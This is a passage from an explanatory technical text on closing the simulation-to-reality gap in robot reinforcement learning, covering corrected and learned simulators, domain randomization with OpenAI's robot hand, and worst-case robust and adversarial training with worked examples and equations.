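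Dao and Fern's tests between two simulators show that the correction must suit the error. When the missing effect was a spring, fitting friction and inertia gave policies far worse than the original. When only friction and inertia were wrong, fitting them worked almost perfectly, while neural-network corrections did not help because they were much harder to optimise. Training a correction to match only one step ahead could even make the simulator worse, because the correction became inaccurate over longer runs.

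### Simulators learned from recordings

Developers can also train a world model on data to serve as the whole simulator. The world model takes the recent camera images and the robot's next action and generates the images that should follow. The policy practises on the generated video, and another model judges whether the policy completed the task. This is useful for cloth, food and other things whose behaviour is hard to describe in equations.

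*WMPO* (2025) describes optimising a robot policy entirely inside a video world model. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a policy trained this way did up to 18 times as well on a robot as one that only imitated demonstrations, and up to twice as well as one trained in a conventional simulator. The second comparison is more informative because, if the measure is the success rate, an 18-fold gain is possible only when the baseline succeeds in fewer than 6% of trials. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a related method used feedback from a world model to raise average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

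*VLAW* (2026) notes that world models tend to be over-optimistic because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. They also model frequent contact and deformable objects poorly. To correct these errors, *VLAW* runs the policy on a real robot and retrains the world model on the results, including the failures. One round may not be enough, because a better policy makes different mistakes, which are missing from the world model's training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore retrains the world model on runs of each updated policy.

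### Training on both kinds of data

Developers can train the policy on real and simulated data together instead of using the real data to correct the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues cite studies in which this helped robots that work from camera images and large pretrained robot models. The simulated data adds variety, while the real data provides examples of real-world conditions.

Adding more simulated data doesn't cancel out the simulator's errors, though. Suppose $p$ is 0.3 in reality but 0.9 in the simulator, and an agent estimates it from ten real rounds and a thousand simulated ones. If every round counts equally, the estimate will be close to 0.9, and the agent will choose the wrong action. Even if the real rounds get half the total weight, the estimate will be around 0.6, which still favours the wrong action. The real rounds need more than two thirds of the weight for the estimate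 to favour the right one. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a more selective method by Niu and colleagues, which penalises learning from simulated experience where it departs strongly from the real dynamics.

### Why training finds the simulator's errors

The main objection to relying on a simulator is that training searches for whatever scores well in it. For each policy $\pi$, the simulated return is the real return plus some error:

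$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

A policy can score well in a simulator because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its return. Suppose a simulator predicts the returns of 999 policies exactly, and the best of these earns 80. For one other policy, it predicts a return of 95 when the real return is 20. The simulator's average error across all 1,000 policies is less than 0.1, yet training will select the one policy it overestimates. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies which exploit simulator flaws can be dangerous to the robot and to people nearby.

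Training can also push a robot into conditions where an omission from the simulator starts to matter. When Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run, it reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 in reality, because the battery could not supply enough current. The simulator had no such limit, which made no difference at walking speed.

More data from the current policy may not reveal these errors. Dao and Fern also tried their method on a humanoid robot that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. Their recordings therefore contained no proper backward walking, and the fitted simulator didn't reproduce the falls. Policies retrained in that simulator failed in the same way.

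Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, show that a learned simulator can match its training data closely and still be wrong about the effect of an action. In their example, an action $a$ raises a ball from height $y$ to $y + a$, apart from some noise. The policy that collected the data kept the ball near a height of 62.5 by choosing actions close to $(62.5 - y)/15$. It pushed hard only when the ball was low, so in the data large actions go with low positions. Substituting $y = 62.5 - 15a$ gives two formulas for the next height that fit the data almost equally well:

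$$y' = y + a \qquad\text{and}\qquad y' = 62.5 - 14a$$

For a ball at 47.5, the usual action is 1, and both formulas predict 48.5. If the agent takes action 2, the first formula correctly predicts 49.5, but the second predicts 34.5. A model trained in the ordinary way learned the pattern in the second formula and predicted that pushing harder would lower the ball.

The same thing happened with data from a food-delivery company. Its staff offered couriers higher allowances when couriers were scarce, so an ordinary model predicted that higher allowances would reduce the supply of couriers. A policy optimised in that model would have cancelled the allowances.

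Chen and colleagues' solution is to train the model $M$ against the policy $\beta$ that would expose its largest errors:

$$\min_M \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\beta}\bigl[\ell(M(s,a),\,s')\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the prediction error. Because $\beta$ can't be run in the real environment, reweighting the existing data approximates its effect. First, a policy is trained to imitate the one that collected the data, and this imitation is run inside the model. Other networks then learn to tell the generated transitions from the real ones. Where the difference is easy to spot, the real examples get more weight in the next round of training, even if they are rare.

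On simulated robot tasks of 10 to 40 steps, policies optimised in these models scored 51.1 on average, compared with 21.1 for policies optimised in ordinary models. A score of 100 corresponds to training in the true environment. Every method failed on one of the three robots, and none of the models gave a reasonable policy over the usual 1,000 steps. At the food-delivery company, allowances planned with the new model improved supply by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points in six cities.

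Reweighting can only emphasize evidence that is already in the data. The ball's controller varied its actions slightly at random, and those small variations make it possible to tell the two formulas apart. If the controller had always chosen the same action at a given height, no weighting of the data could have shown which formula was right.

### How exact the copy has to be

Aljalbout and colleagues accept that nobody can build an exact copy of the real environment, but they argue that an exact copy is unnecessary if the policy tolerates the remaining difference. They recommend reducing the simulator's errors as far as is practical and then training the policy to cope with the rest, for example by varying the simulator's parameters. They also cite work in which models that were most accurate around high-return behaviour led to better control than models that were equally accurate everywhere.

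Engineers can check whether a simulator is good enough by running several policies both in it and on the real robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A simulator that overstates every policy's speed by 20% still ranks them correctly, so engineers can use it to choose between them. But the correlation covers only the policies they tested, and further training may produce one that exploits an error none of the others encountered. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore advise engineers to test the trained policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator to match the results, and train again.

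## Training across many varied simulators

Even after careful measurement, engineers know some quantities only roughly. They may be fairly sure that a floor's friction coefficient lies between 0.4 and 1.2 without knowing the exact value. They can train a policy in simulation on many values in that range, so that the real floor resembles those it has already walked on. This method is called domain randomization, and Aljalbout and colleagues count it among the most popular ways to cope with the reality gap. Roboticists have used it to train four-legged walkers, robot hands and a drone that beat human champions in races.

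### The objective and one training loop

Let $\theta$ stand for the simulator's settings and $P$ for the distribution from which the designers draw them. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\bigl[J_\theta(\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with settings $\theta$. Designers usually pick a range for each setting and draw values uniformly from it.

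A well-known early example comes from the company OpenAI. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm until it reached a requested orientation. Their training loop went like this:

1. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws new physical settings and keeps them until the episode ends. The block's size varies by up to 5%, friction by 30% and masses by 50%, while the damping of the joints varies from 0.3 to 3 times its measured value.
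2. The policy moves the simulated hand. It receives no information about the settings except what it can infer from the hand and block.
3. At each step, the simulator adds noise to the observations and actions. It also delays actions and gives the block small random pushes.
4. After many such episodes, PPO adjusts the policy to increase its average return, and the loop starts again with new settings.

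The random pushes were added because varying the simulator's settings, such as friction and mass, can't account for every difference between the simulator and the real hand. The real hand moves its joints with tendons and has soft surfaces, while the simulator applied torques directly to the joints and treated every surface as rigid. A policy that tolerates unexplained pushes may also tolerate some of these differences.

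### What happened on the real hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues counted how many orientations in a row the real hand reached before it dropped the block, ran out of time or got to 50. They tested five policies in ten trials each:

| Variation during training | Median orientations reached |
|---|---|
| Everything varied | 13 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical settings | 2 |
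| No pushes, delays or other unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No variation at all | 0 |

With everything varied in training, individual trials ranged from 1 to 50, so the difference between the medians of 13 and 8.5 may be luck. Luck can't easily explain the difference between 13 and 0, because the policy trained without variation never got past 6. Observation noise mattered more when the hand located the block with ordinary cameras instead of a precise tracking system. With cameras, leaving the noise out of training cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

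Varying the simulators did not close the performance gap between simulation and the real hand. The policy with a median of 13 on the real hand had a median of 50 in simulation. Training also took much longer. Learning to turn the block in a single simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing), while reaching the same performance across all the variations took about 100 years (50 hours of computing).

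Computing has since become much cheaper, but the method has changed little. *DexHOT* (2026) describes training a robot hand in 524,288 simulated environments that randomize masses, sizes, friction, delays and pushes much as in 2018. The simulations also tilt the hand by up to 30 degrees, and training begins in weak gravity. As in 2018, the policy has memory, so it can use what happened earlier in the episode.

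### Why memory pays

In the two-action example, suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the designers train on both. A policy without memory takes action 1 with some fixed probability $x$ in every round. It reaches the good state with probability $x$ when $p = 1$ and $1-x$ when $p = 0$, which averages one half for any $x$. Every policy without memory therefore has an average return of 2.37, half the return of an agent that knows $p$.

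Now let the policy remember. It flips a coin once, tries the chosen action and sees where it leads. If the action led to the good state, the policy keeps to it, and otherwise it keeps to the other action. Only the first reward is in doubt, so the return is

$$0.9 \times \left(0.5 + \frac{0.81}{0.19}\right) = 4.29$$

An agent that knew $p$ from the start would earn 4.74. One round of experience is enough to recover most of the difference, but only a policy with memory can use that experience.

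Memory can also help without revealing which environment the agent is in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example from control theory, where the task is to keep a quantity $x$ close to zero:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t$$

The controller chooses $u_t$, and $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, any deviation grows by 10% per step. If a controller without memory sets $u_t = k x_t$, each step multiplies the deviation by $a + k$, so the deviation shrinks only if $a + k$ is between −1 and 1. That requires a negative $k$ when $a = 1.1$ and a positive $k$ when $a = -1.1$, so no single $k$ works for both.

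The rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous value instead of the current one, does work for both systems. Without control, each system multiplies a deviation by $a^2 = 1.21$ over two steps, whichever sign $a$ has, so the controller can use the previous value to choose which way to push without ever learning the sign. The deviation eventually shrinks by about 15% per step in either system.

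The policy for OpenAI's robot hand used a type of network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced it with a policy that had no memory, the median fell from 13 orientations to 3.5 or 3, depending on how they trained the replacement. They ran these tests at different times on a hand that often needed repairs, so some of the difference may come from the hardware. Their simulator results show more clearly when memory helps, because the two kinds of policy learned equally fast and performed equally well without variation, and memory became useful only once the physical settings varied.

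After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from the network's internal state, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

### When variety is enough

Training across many simulators gives the policy no data from the real environment, so it is not obvious that the policy should do well there. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that it can under certain conditions. They consider $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real environment exactly, and the policy with memory that has the highest average return across them. They then examine how large this policy's regret in the real environment can be over $H$ steps.

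Suppose someone can construct a simpler policy with memory whose regret is at most $C$ in every simulator. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average regret is also at most $C$, and its total regret across all $M$ simulators is at most $MC$. Regret is never negative, so the randomized policy's regret in the one simulator that matches reality is also at most $MC$.

The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small $C$. If any two simulators clearly differ in the effect of some action, the policy can try those actions, rule out the wrong simulators and then act as well as possible. Most of the loss occurs near the beginning, and the bound grows only with powers of $\log H$. If some simulators are nearly identical, the policy may never tell them apart, but confusing them costs little at each step. For that case, Chen and colleagues bound the regret by

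$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where $D$ limits how many steps it takes on average to get from any state to any other. When a task becomes a hundred times as long, this bound grows only a little more than tenfold, so the loss per step falls. Chen and colleagues also show that in the hardest cases no policy can avoid a regret that grows with $\sqrt{H}$.

The condition behind $D$ is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose the agent in the two-action example cannot return to the start from the bad state. It still learns $p$ from its first try, but half the time that try leaves it stuck in the bad state. Its average return is 2.37, and memory does not increase it. A robot that breaks when it falls has much the same problem.

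The bound is also loose. If the unstated constant is 1, $D$ is 2 and there are ten simulators, the bound stays above the largest possible regret for about the first 53,000 steps, or 18 minutes at fifty steps a second. The theorem is more useful as evidence that varied simulators and memory should be used together than as a guarantee for any particular robot.

### Letting the range grow

Someone still has to choose the ranges. In their 2018 work, OpenAI's researchers tuned them by hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this with a method that widens each range as the policy improves:

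1. Training starts in a single simulator with settings measured on the real hand.
2. From time to time, the algorithm picks one setting at random and fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range. It draws all the other settings from their ranges as usual.
3. It runs the policy there and records how many goals the policy reaches.
4. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outward by a fixed amount. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end back inward.
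5. Meanwhile, most training continues on settings drawn from the current ranges.

The policy thus learns an easy version of the task first, and nobody has to guess how much variation it can handle. Akkaya and colleagues also expected training to produce a network that adapts to whichever environment it is in, because a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each of an ever-growing number of environments.

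OpenAI used the method to train the same model of hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A standard program calculated which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only how to turn them without dropping the cube. Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% when it needed the maximum of 26. If rotations succeed or fail independently, a 60% success rate over 15 rotations requires about 97% reliability on each.

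Variety only partly explains this result. Akkaya and colleagues also corrected how the simulated fingers bend and fitted their movement to recordings of the real hand, which improved performance significantly. Automatic widening also has a limit, because it shows which variations the policy can handle, and these may not be the ones the policy will meet in reality.

### Fitting the range to real data

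Recordings from the real environment can narrow the range to plausible values. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, argue that sampling uniformly from a range wastes such data. They note that Chen and colleagues' bound grows as $N^3 \log N$ in the number $N$ of candidate simulators, at least when the simulators clearly differ. Increasing $N$ from 10 to 100 makes the bound 2,000 times as large.

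Their alternative takes a fixed log of real transitions and fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the simulator's settings. It chooses the distribution that makes the log most probable:

$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma} \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\bigl[P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]$$

The designers then train a policy on simulators drawn from this distribution, a compromise between fitting a single simulator and randomizing widely. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the distribution narrows towards the true settings as the log grows. They also report that DROPO, an existing method of this kind, gave better transfer on standard benchmarks than uniform ranges.

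The proof assumes that the simulator's form is right and that only one distribution fits the data. The second assumption can fail even in the two-action example. Suppose action 1 leads to the good state in 60% of logged rounds. A single simulator with $p = 0.6$ fits this log exactly as well as a mixture in which $p$ is 1 in 60% of simulators and 0 in the rest, because the formula averages over the settings separately for each transition. A policy trained on the mixture learns to treat the first outcome as conclusive. If $p$ is really 0.6, that policy may settle on the worse action four times in ten.

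### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Any range, fitted or not, is a guess about what matters. OpenAI's robot hand could rotate a ball only a few times in a row, possibly because Andrychowicz and colleagues had not varied any of the settings that affect rolling. But a robot can still partly succeed when the true value lies outside the range. Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot completed 54% of its test on a floor more slippery than any it had trained on.

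Making every range very wide can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a robot can walk fast, which earns a reward of 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a slippery one, or slowly, which earns 6 on either. Walking slowly has the higher average reward once more than 40% of the simulated floors are slippery. If the designers add slippery floors past that share to be safe, the robot will walk slowly everywhere, including in a building where every floor is dry. A policy with memory can avoid this only if the robot can test the floor without falling.

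Chen and colleagues' theory supports this. With a continuous range of settings, their bound is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real environment. Widening the range usually lowers that probability, which makes the bound larger. Fujinami and colleagues' proof that training finds the best controller also requires the varied systems to be sufficiently similar, although they think this condition may be stricter than necessary.

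Besides making a policy cautious, a badly chosen range can lower its average performance even across the conditions it trained on. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with and without variation in mass and friction, then tested them all on the range used for the randomized training. Randomization more than doubled the average return of a one-legged hopper, from 1,182 to 2,662. For a running robot called Half-Cheetah, it cut the average from 5,659 to 3,864. The randomized Half-Cheetah policy ran well on slippery ground but poorly elsewhere.

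The objective can't fully explain the result, because the ordinary policy had the higher average on the same range, and a method that found the highest average would have done at least as well. Vinitsky and colleagues partly attribute the result to the difficulty of the optimisation. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomization gave the most robust policy.

### What an average hides

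Even with perfect optimisation, maximising average return ignores how much a policy's return varies between environments. In the two-action example at even odds, a policy that always takes action 1 has the same average return as one that flips a coin in every round. The first earns either 4.74 or nothing, depending on the environment, while the second earns 2.37 in both. Domain randomization rates the two policies equally, but the difference might matter a great deal to someone who will deploy the system only once.

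Rare failures may barely change a policy's average score. If one policy earns 90 in 999 simulators and 0 in the last, its average is 89.9, which is higher than that of a policy that earns 85 in all 1,000. The simulators that cause such failures need not be strange. For example, a robot might fall only when friction, payload and delay are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If these settings are drawn independently, one simulator in a thousand has this combination. Akkaya and colleagues' method would also seldom test it, because it sets one parameter at a time to its limit and draws the others at random.

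Aljalbout and colleagues make a similar point about tests on real robots, where two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in how badly they fail. A designer who knows which failures are unacceptable can train more often on the settings that cause them, but must again guess those settings in advance. A more drastic remedy is to drop the average and judge each policy by its return in the worst environment the designers consider possible.

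## Training for the worst case within stated limits

Average performance across environments can hide rare failures. Calculating it also requires knowing how likely each environment is, and engineers often have no estimate they could defend. They may know that a floor's friction lies between 0.4 and 1.2 but not how often it is below 0.5. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) argues that optimising the average can be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires a system to work even in environments that barely affect the average.

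Worst-case training needs only the limits. Designers specify the set of environments that they consider possible, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; J_P(\pi)$$

Here $J_P(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$. An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP. Theorists often treat it as a game in which the designer chooses a policy, then an imagined opponent called "nature" picks the environment in the set where that policy has the lowest return. Nature keeps the same environment for the whole task, whereas a real opponent could change its behaviour partway through.

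A policy that earns 90 in 999 of 1,000 simulators and 0 in the other loses by this standard to one that earns 85 in all of them, and it would still lose if the bad simulator were one in a billion. EPOpt, a method that Vinitsky and colleagues discuss, is a compromise that trains only on the small share of simulators where the policy does worst. If that share is 1%, the first policy averages 81 and still loses, but if it is 10%, the policy averages 89.1 and wins. EPOpt is less extreme, but it again depends on how often each simulator occurs.

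### The two-action example under worst-case return

Suppose the designers know only that $p$ is some fixed number from 0 to 1. A policy without memory that takes action 1 with probability $x$ reaches the good state with probability $xp + (1-x)(1-p)$. This is lowest either at $p = 0$, where it equals $1-x$, or at $p = 1$, where it equals $x$. The smaller of these two values is largest when $x = 1/2$, so the best such policy flips a fair coin in every round and guarantees a return of 2.37. Memory can't raise this guarantee, because at $p = 1/2$ the two actions are equally good and every policy earns 2.37.

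If $p$ can only be 0 or 1, memory does help. A policy that tries an action at random and switches if it fails earns 4.29 in either case. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the same policy earns

$$0.9\left(0.5 + \frac{0.81}{0.19}\,\bigl[p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr]\right)$$

This is 2.37 at $p = 1/2$ and higher everywhere else, for example 3.06 at $p = 0.8$. This policy still has the same worst-case return as the coin-flipping one, although it is never worse and nearly always better. The two policies do differ in regret, which is a less cautious objective.

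Now suppose each action's probability of leading to the good state can vary independently between 0 and 1. In the worst case both probabilities are 0 and every policy earns nothing, so worst-case return gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. This case is impossible in the original example, where one action always works whenever the other always fails. Designers may allow it anyway, because letting the probabilities vary independently makes the calculation much easier.

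### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

An uncertainty set is rectangular if its parts can vary independently, just as any horizontal position in a rectangle can be paired with any vertical position. In an s-rectangular set, the transition probabilities vary independently across states, but those for different actions in the same state can still be linked. In an sa-rectangular set, they vary independently across state-action pairs. The two-action example with a single $p$ is s-rectangular because $p$ matters only at the start. Giving each action its own probability makes it sa-rectangular.

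In an sa-rectangular set, the best guaranteed return $V(s)$ from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the allowed probability distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Apart from the minimum, this is the ordinary equation for the best return in an MDP. Dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a long problem out of one-step problems, solves it as follows:

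1. Start with any guess for $V$, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the allowed distribution $q$ that gives the lowest sum.
3. In each state, take the action for which this lowest sum is highest, and make that sum the new $V(s)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Each repetition multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the error falls at least tenfold in 22 repetitions when $\gamma = 0.9$ and in about 230 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

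In an s-rectangular set, the agent must choose the probabilities of all its actions in a state before nature responds, and the best choice may be random. Let $V$ be the value of the start state in the two-action example, with $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1. The good state is worth $1 + 0.9V$ and the bad one $0.9V$. With a fair coin, $V = 0.9(0.5 + 0.9V)$, which gives 2.37 again. Grand-Clément notes that random choices can be hard to explain to practitioners, such as when the action is a patient's treatment.

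He also proves that memory cannot raise the guarantee in an s-rectangular set that is closed and convex. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. The set with only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ is not convex, which is why memory helped there. In a closed sa-rectangular set, neither memory nor random choice raises the guarantee.

Rectangularity is often unrealistic. A real floor has much the same friction from one step to the next, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery whenever the robot needs grip and sticky whenever its foot drags. A robot trained for such a floor may walk more cautiously than any real floor requires.

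### Why linked states are hard to handle

Dynamic programming solves each state separately, which can go wrong if the same unknown number affects several states. In a small example adapted from Grand-Clément, a fair coin puts the agent in state A or state B for a single step. In A, the agent's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In B, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns $2p-1$ on average. The designers know only that $p$ is between 0 and 1.

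Considered alone, B calls for the safe action, because the risky one earns −1 if $p = 0$. With the safe action in B, the agent's average return before the coin lands is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$, which is 0 in the worst case. But suppose the agent plans to choose randomly between the two actions in B, with equal probability. Its average return is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

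whatever $p$ is. This plan has the better guarantee because a low $p$, which makes the risky action bad in B, makes A more rewarding. The step-by-step calculation misses this because it lets nature use $p = 1$ in A and $p = 0$ in B.

The problem extends beyond this example. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included.

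Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The proof uses a traveller on a network of $n$ cities joined by one-way roads, who earns 1 on each visit home. The probabilities of taking each road can vary, but those of the roads into each city must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. The rule for incoming roads links the probabilities at different cities, so the set isn't rectangular.

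Nature minimizes the return by making the traveller come home as rarely as possible. The average time between visits home can't exceed $n$ steps, and nature can lower the return to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if some tour visits every city exactly once before coming home. A method that could always calculate the worst-case return could therefore tell us whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

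### Building the set from data

Engineers can estimate the transition probabilities from recorded data and define a set that includes all transition probabilities within a chosen distance of the estimate. The distance can be smaller for actions they have observed more often. Grand-Clément shows that if the set contains the true environment with 95% probability, the policy achieves at least its guaranteed return with at least 95% probability.

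Suppose action 1 led to the good state in 80% of recorded rounds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a range that contains the true $p$ with at least 95% probability. After 10 rounds, the range is 0.37 to 1. It includes $1/2$, so the best guarantee is still 2.37. After 100 rounds, the range is 0.66 to 0.94, and always taking action 1 guarantees 3.15. After 1,000 rounds, the guarantee is 3.59, close to the 3.79 that action 1 earns when $p$ is exactly 0.8.

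More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the difference between training and deployment. If the 1,000 rounds came from a simulator, they mostly measure $p$ in the simulator. Designers then have to widen the set by judgement, and the guarantee applies only if the widened set contains the real environment.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study sets that measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the simulator gives the next state the distribution $p$, nature may choose any distribution $q$ with

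$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{s'} q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')} \le \delta$$

A KL set can make rare events common, but it can't add events that the simulator leaves out. If a simulated robot has a 1% chance of falling at some step, the highest chance allowed is about 8% with $\delta = 0.1$ and almost 100% with $\delta = 4.6$. But if the robot never falls at that step in the simulator, no value of $\delta$ allows a fall, because the divergence would be infinite.

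An advantage of KL sets is that the minimum in the Bellman equation is easy to calculate. For a set of next-state values $V$, it is

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_q[V] \;=\; \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-V/\lambda}\bigr] - \lambda\delta\right\}$$

The computer has to search for only one number, $\lambda$, however many next states there are. The expectation on the right uses only the simulator's own distribution, so the computer can estimate it from simulator samples.

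### How much data the guarantee takes

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Wang and colleagues assume that the learner can ask a simulator for a next state after any action in any state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

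samples, apart from constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound for KL sets was larger by a factor of $1/\bigl(p_\wedge(1-\gamma)\bigr)$, where $p_\wedge$ is the smallest transition probability in the simulator that isn't zero. For $\delta$ between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues reduce the factor to

$$1 + \min\left\{e^{\delta/p_\wedge},\; \frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{p_\wedge},\; \frac{1}{p_\wedge}\right\} + \frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{1-\gamma}$$

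With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a probability of 0.001 for the rarest outcome, the old bound is 100,000 times the ordinary requirement and the new one is 111 times. These figures ignore constants, so they show how the bounds scale rather than how many samples a project would need.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs in the hardest cases. If $\delta$ is 0.1 in the same example, the lower bound is about 11 times the ordinary requirement and the upper bound is about 350 times, so the exact number needed is still unknown. The requirement is clearer when $\delta$ is very small or large. When $\delta$ is tiny, it is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. When $\delta$ is at least $\log(1/p_\wedge)$, the limits allow environments in which any one of the possible outcomes is certain. The learner then needs to know only which outcomes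 are possible, and about $SA/p_\wedge$ samples are enough.

Caution doesn't always require more data. For sets that use total variation distance, Wang and colleagues cite a requirement of about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\min\left\{\frac{1}{\delta},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is a tenth of the ordinary requirement. The choice of distance measure therefore affects how much data designers will need.

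All these results are for problems with a finite number of states. Naik and colleagues' walking robot has 45 inputs, so even if each were rounded to one of ten values, there would be $10^{45}$ states. We also cannot tell from these results whether the real environment is in the set.

### Learning the adversary

For large problems, a second neural network can take the place of nature. Pinto and colleagues introduced this approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in 2017. In their version, the second network, or adversary, applied forces to chosen joints of a simulated robot. In the version that Vinitsky and colleagues tested in 2020, the adversary adds its own action $b_t$ to the agent's action $a_t$, and training aims at

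$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\, a_t + b_t)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the adversary's policy. The adversary's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed, and the two train together. A limit on the adversary's strength replaces the uncertainty set. Vinitsky and colleagues allowed each component of the agent's action to range from −1 to 1 and each component of the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25.

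An agent trained against a single adversary can learn to counter only that adversary. Suppose a robot is learning to walk east while the adversary imitates a wind from the north. The robot learns to lean into that wind, and it may fall when the wind drops or comes from the south. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained the agent against a population of adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. If the agent learns to counter one of them, another can gain by pushing in a different direction.

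They tested for this weakness by pairing agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against the others, so a good training score did not guarantee good performance against a new adversary. Agents trained with three adversaries held up against unfamiliar ones.

Vinitsky and colleagues then tested the agents without any adversary, on eight altered versions of each simulated robot that had high friction on some body parts and low friction on others. The average rewards over ten training runs were:

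| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of adversaries did far better than domain randomization on Half-Cheetah, about as well on Hopper and worse on Ant. These results are averages, so they don't show which method did best in the worst case. They suggest that a population is a reasonable choice when designers don't know which physical properties to vary. Adding adversaries did not always help, and on Hopper performance peaked at three.

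An adversary prepares the agent only for the kinds of disturbance it can produce, and an added action can't imitate every change in mass or friction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021) criticises earlier methods because designers had to specify the disturbance in advance. Its own adversarial method made simulated robots more robust to changes in both friction and body mass.

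Adversaries can also alter what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that calculate which small change to the input would most affect a network's output. An agent that trains against these attacks may learn to tolerate faulty readings, which is a different skill from walking on a slippery floor.

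### Keeping the adversary within feasible limits

A strong adversary can make a task impossible. Lanier and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. One cabinet is easy to reach, one is harder, and one is locked. The robot loses reward if it tries and fails. An adversary that is allowed to hide the bowl in the locked cabinet will do so, and the robot's best response is never to try. A robot that learns this is useless in a building where people always keep the bowl in a cabinet that opens.

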